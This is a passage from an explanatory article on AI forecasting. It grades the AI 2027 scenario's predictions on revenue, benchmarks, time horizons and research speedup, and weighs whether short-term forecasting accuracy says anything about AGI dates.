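- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, and the scenario had predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value** was behind. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the date in the scenario.
- **Programming scores** were behind. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.
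- **Time horizons** were either on pace or well behind. They grew at 1.04 times the rate in the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the rate on the graph published with it, because the graph contained an error.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category. Across all the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they consider those figures less informative.

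The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that AI's help with AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This is a serious objection because that help drives everything in the second half of the scenario. The scenario's defenders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Todd's figures support this. The scenario gave the largest company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

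In August 2026 the group raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the group had new data but had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench scores had been among those rising more slowly than predicted, so leaving them out probably raised the grade. The update also lists some wrong predictions that can't be graded as a percentage. For example, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as far as the group could tell, and Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's leading company.

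By November, the group thought AI's help with research had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic and calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Their calculation depends on METR's disputed estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

A grade of 70% to 90% is very good for a scenario that many people considered far-fetched, and Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But the predictions graded so far are mostly about AI getting steadily better at programming and earning more money. A good record on 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence for the scenario's most distinctive claim, that AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027.

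### From short-term accuracy to AGI dates

So far, the people who forecast AI best over one year have not given similar dates for AGI. If they had, it would make sense to trust those dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. However, someone who expects HLMI in 2060 can make the same forecast for next year's benchmarks if they think benchmarks reveal less about how close HLMI is. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, whose timelines differ by decades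 largely for this reason.

The 2022 tournament had a similar result for long-term dangers. Participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Like forecasts of AGI, those forecasts required people to reason from the next few years to the distant future.

Benchmark scores can also improve much faster than AI's usefulness. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. The survey's results partly support him. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, so outscoring human experts on it doesn't mean that AI can run a research project. The main evidence against him is revenue, which even enthusiasts underestimated,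 since customers presumably pay for AI because it is useful to them. But a company can earn a great deal from AI that is excellent at programming and mediocre at most other jobs.

Moving AGI forecasts earlier to correct for past errors gives different dates depending on which error is used. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a famous problem, but it took less than two, so their estimate was about 17 times too long. LEAP's experts implicitly put AGI at about 2057, a wait of 31 years. If that is also 17 times too long, AGI will arrive in early 2028. If it is nearly three times too long, as the tournament experts' forecast of Olympiad gold was, AGI will arrive in the late 2030s.

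This correction isn't much use, because it can move the date earlier or later depending on which past forecasts it is based on. Both examples are from mathematics, where a computer can often check the work and AI has improved unusually fast. Using forecasts about green hydrogen, or Simon's forecasts, would move the date later.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so their new forecasts may not repeat an old error. Todd says his forecasts improved after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as they did on FrontierMath after o3. The forecasts from LEAP's spring panel might have been too slow by several years or several decades, and its next ones could be too fast.

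AI systems that make forecasts may eventually help, but nobody has yet scored either them or people on a date for AGI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds. One of the first tests of AGI forecasts will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
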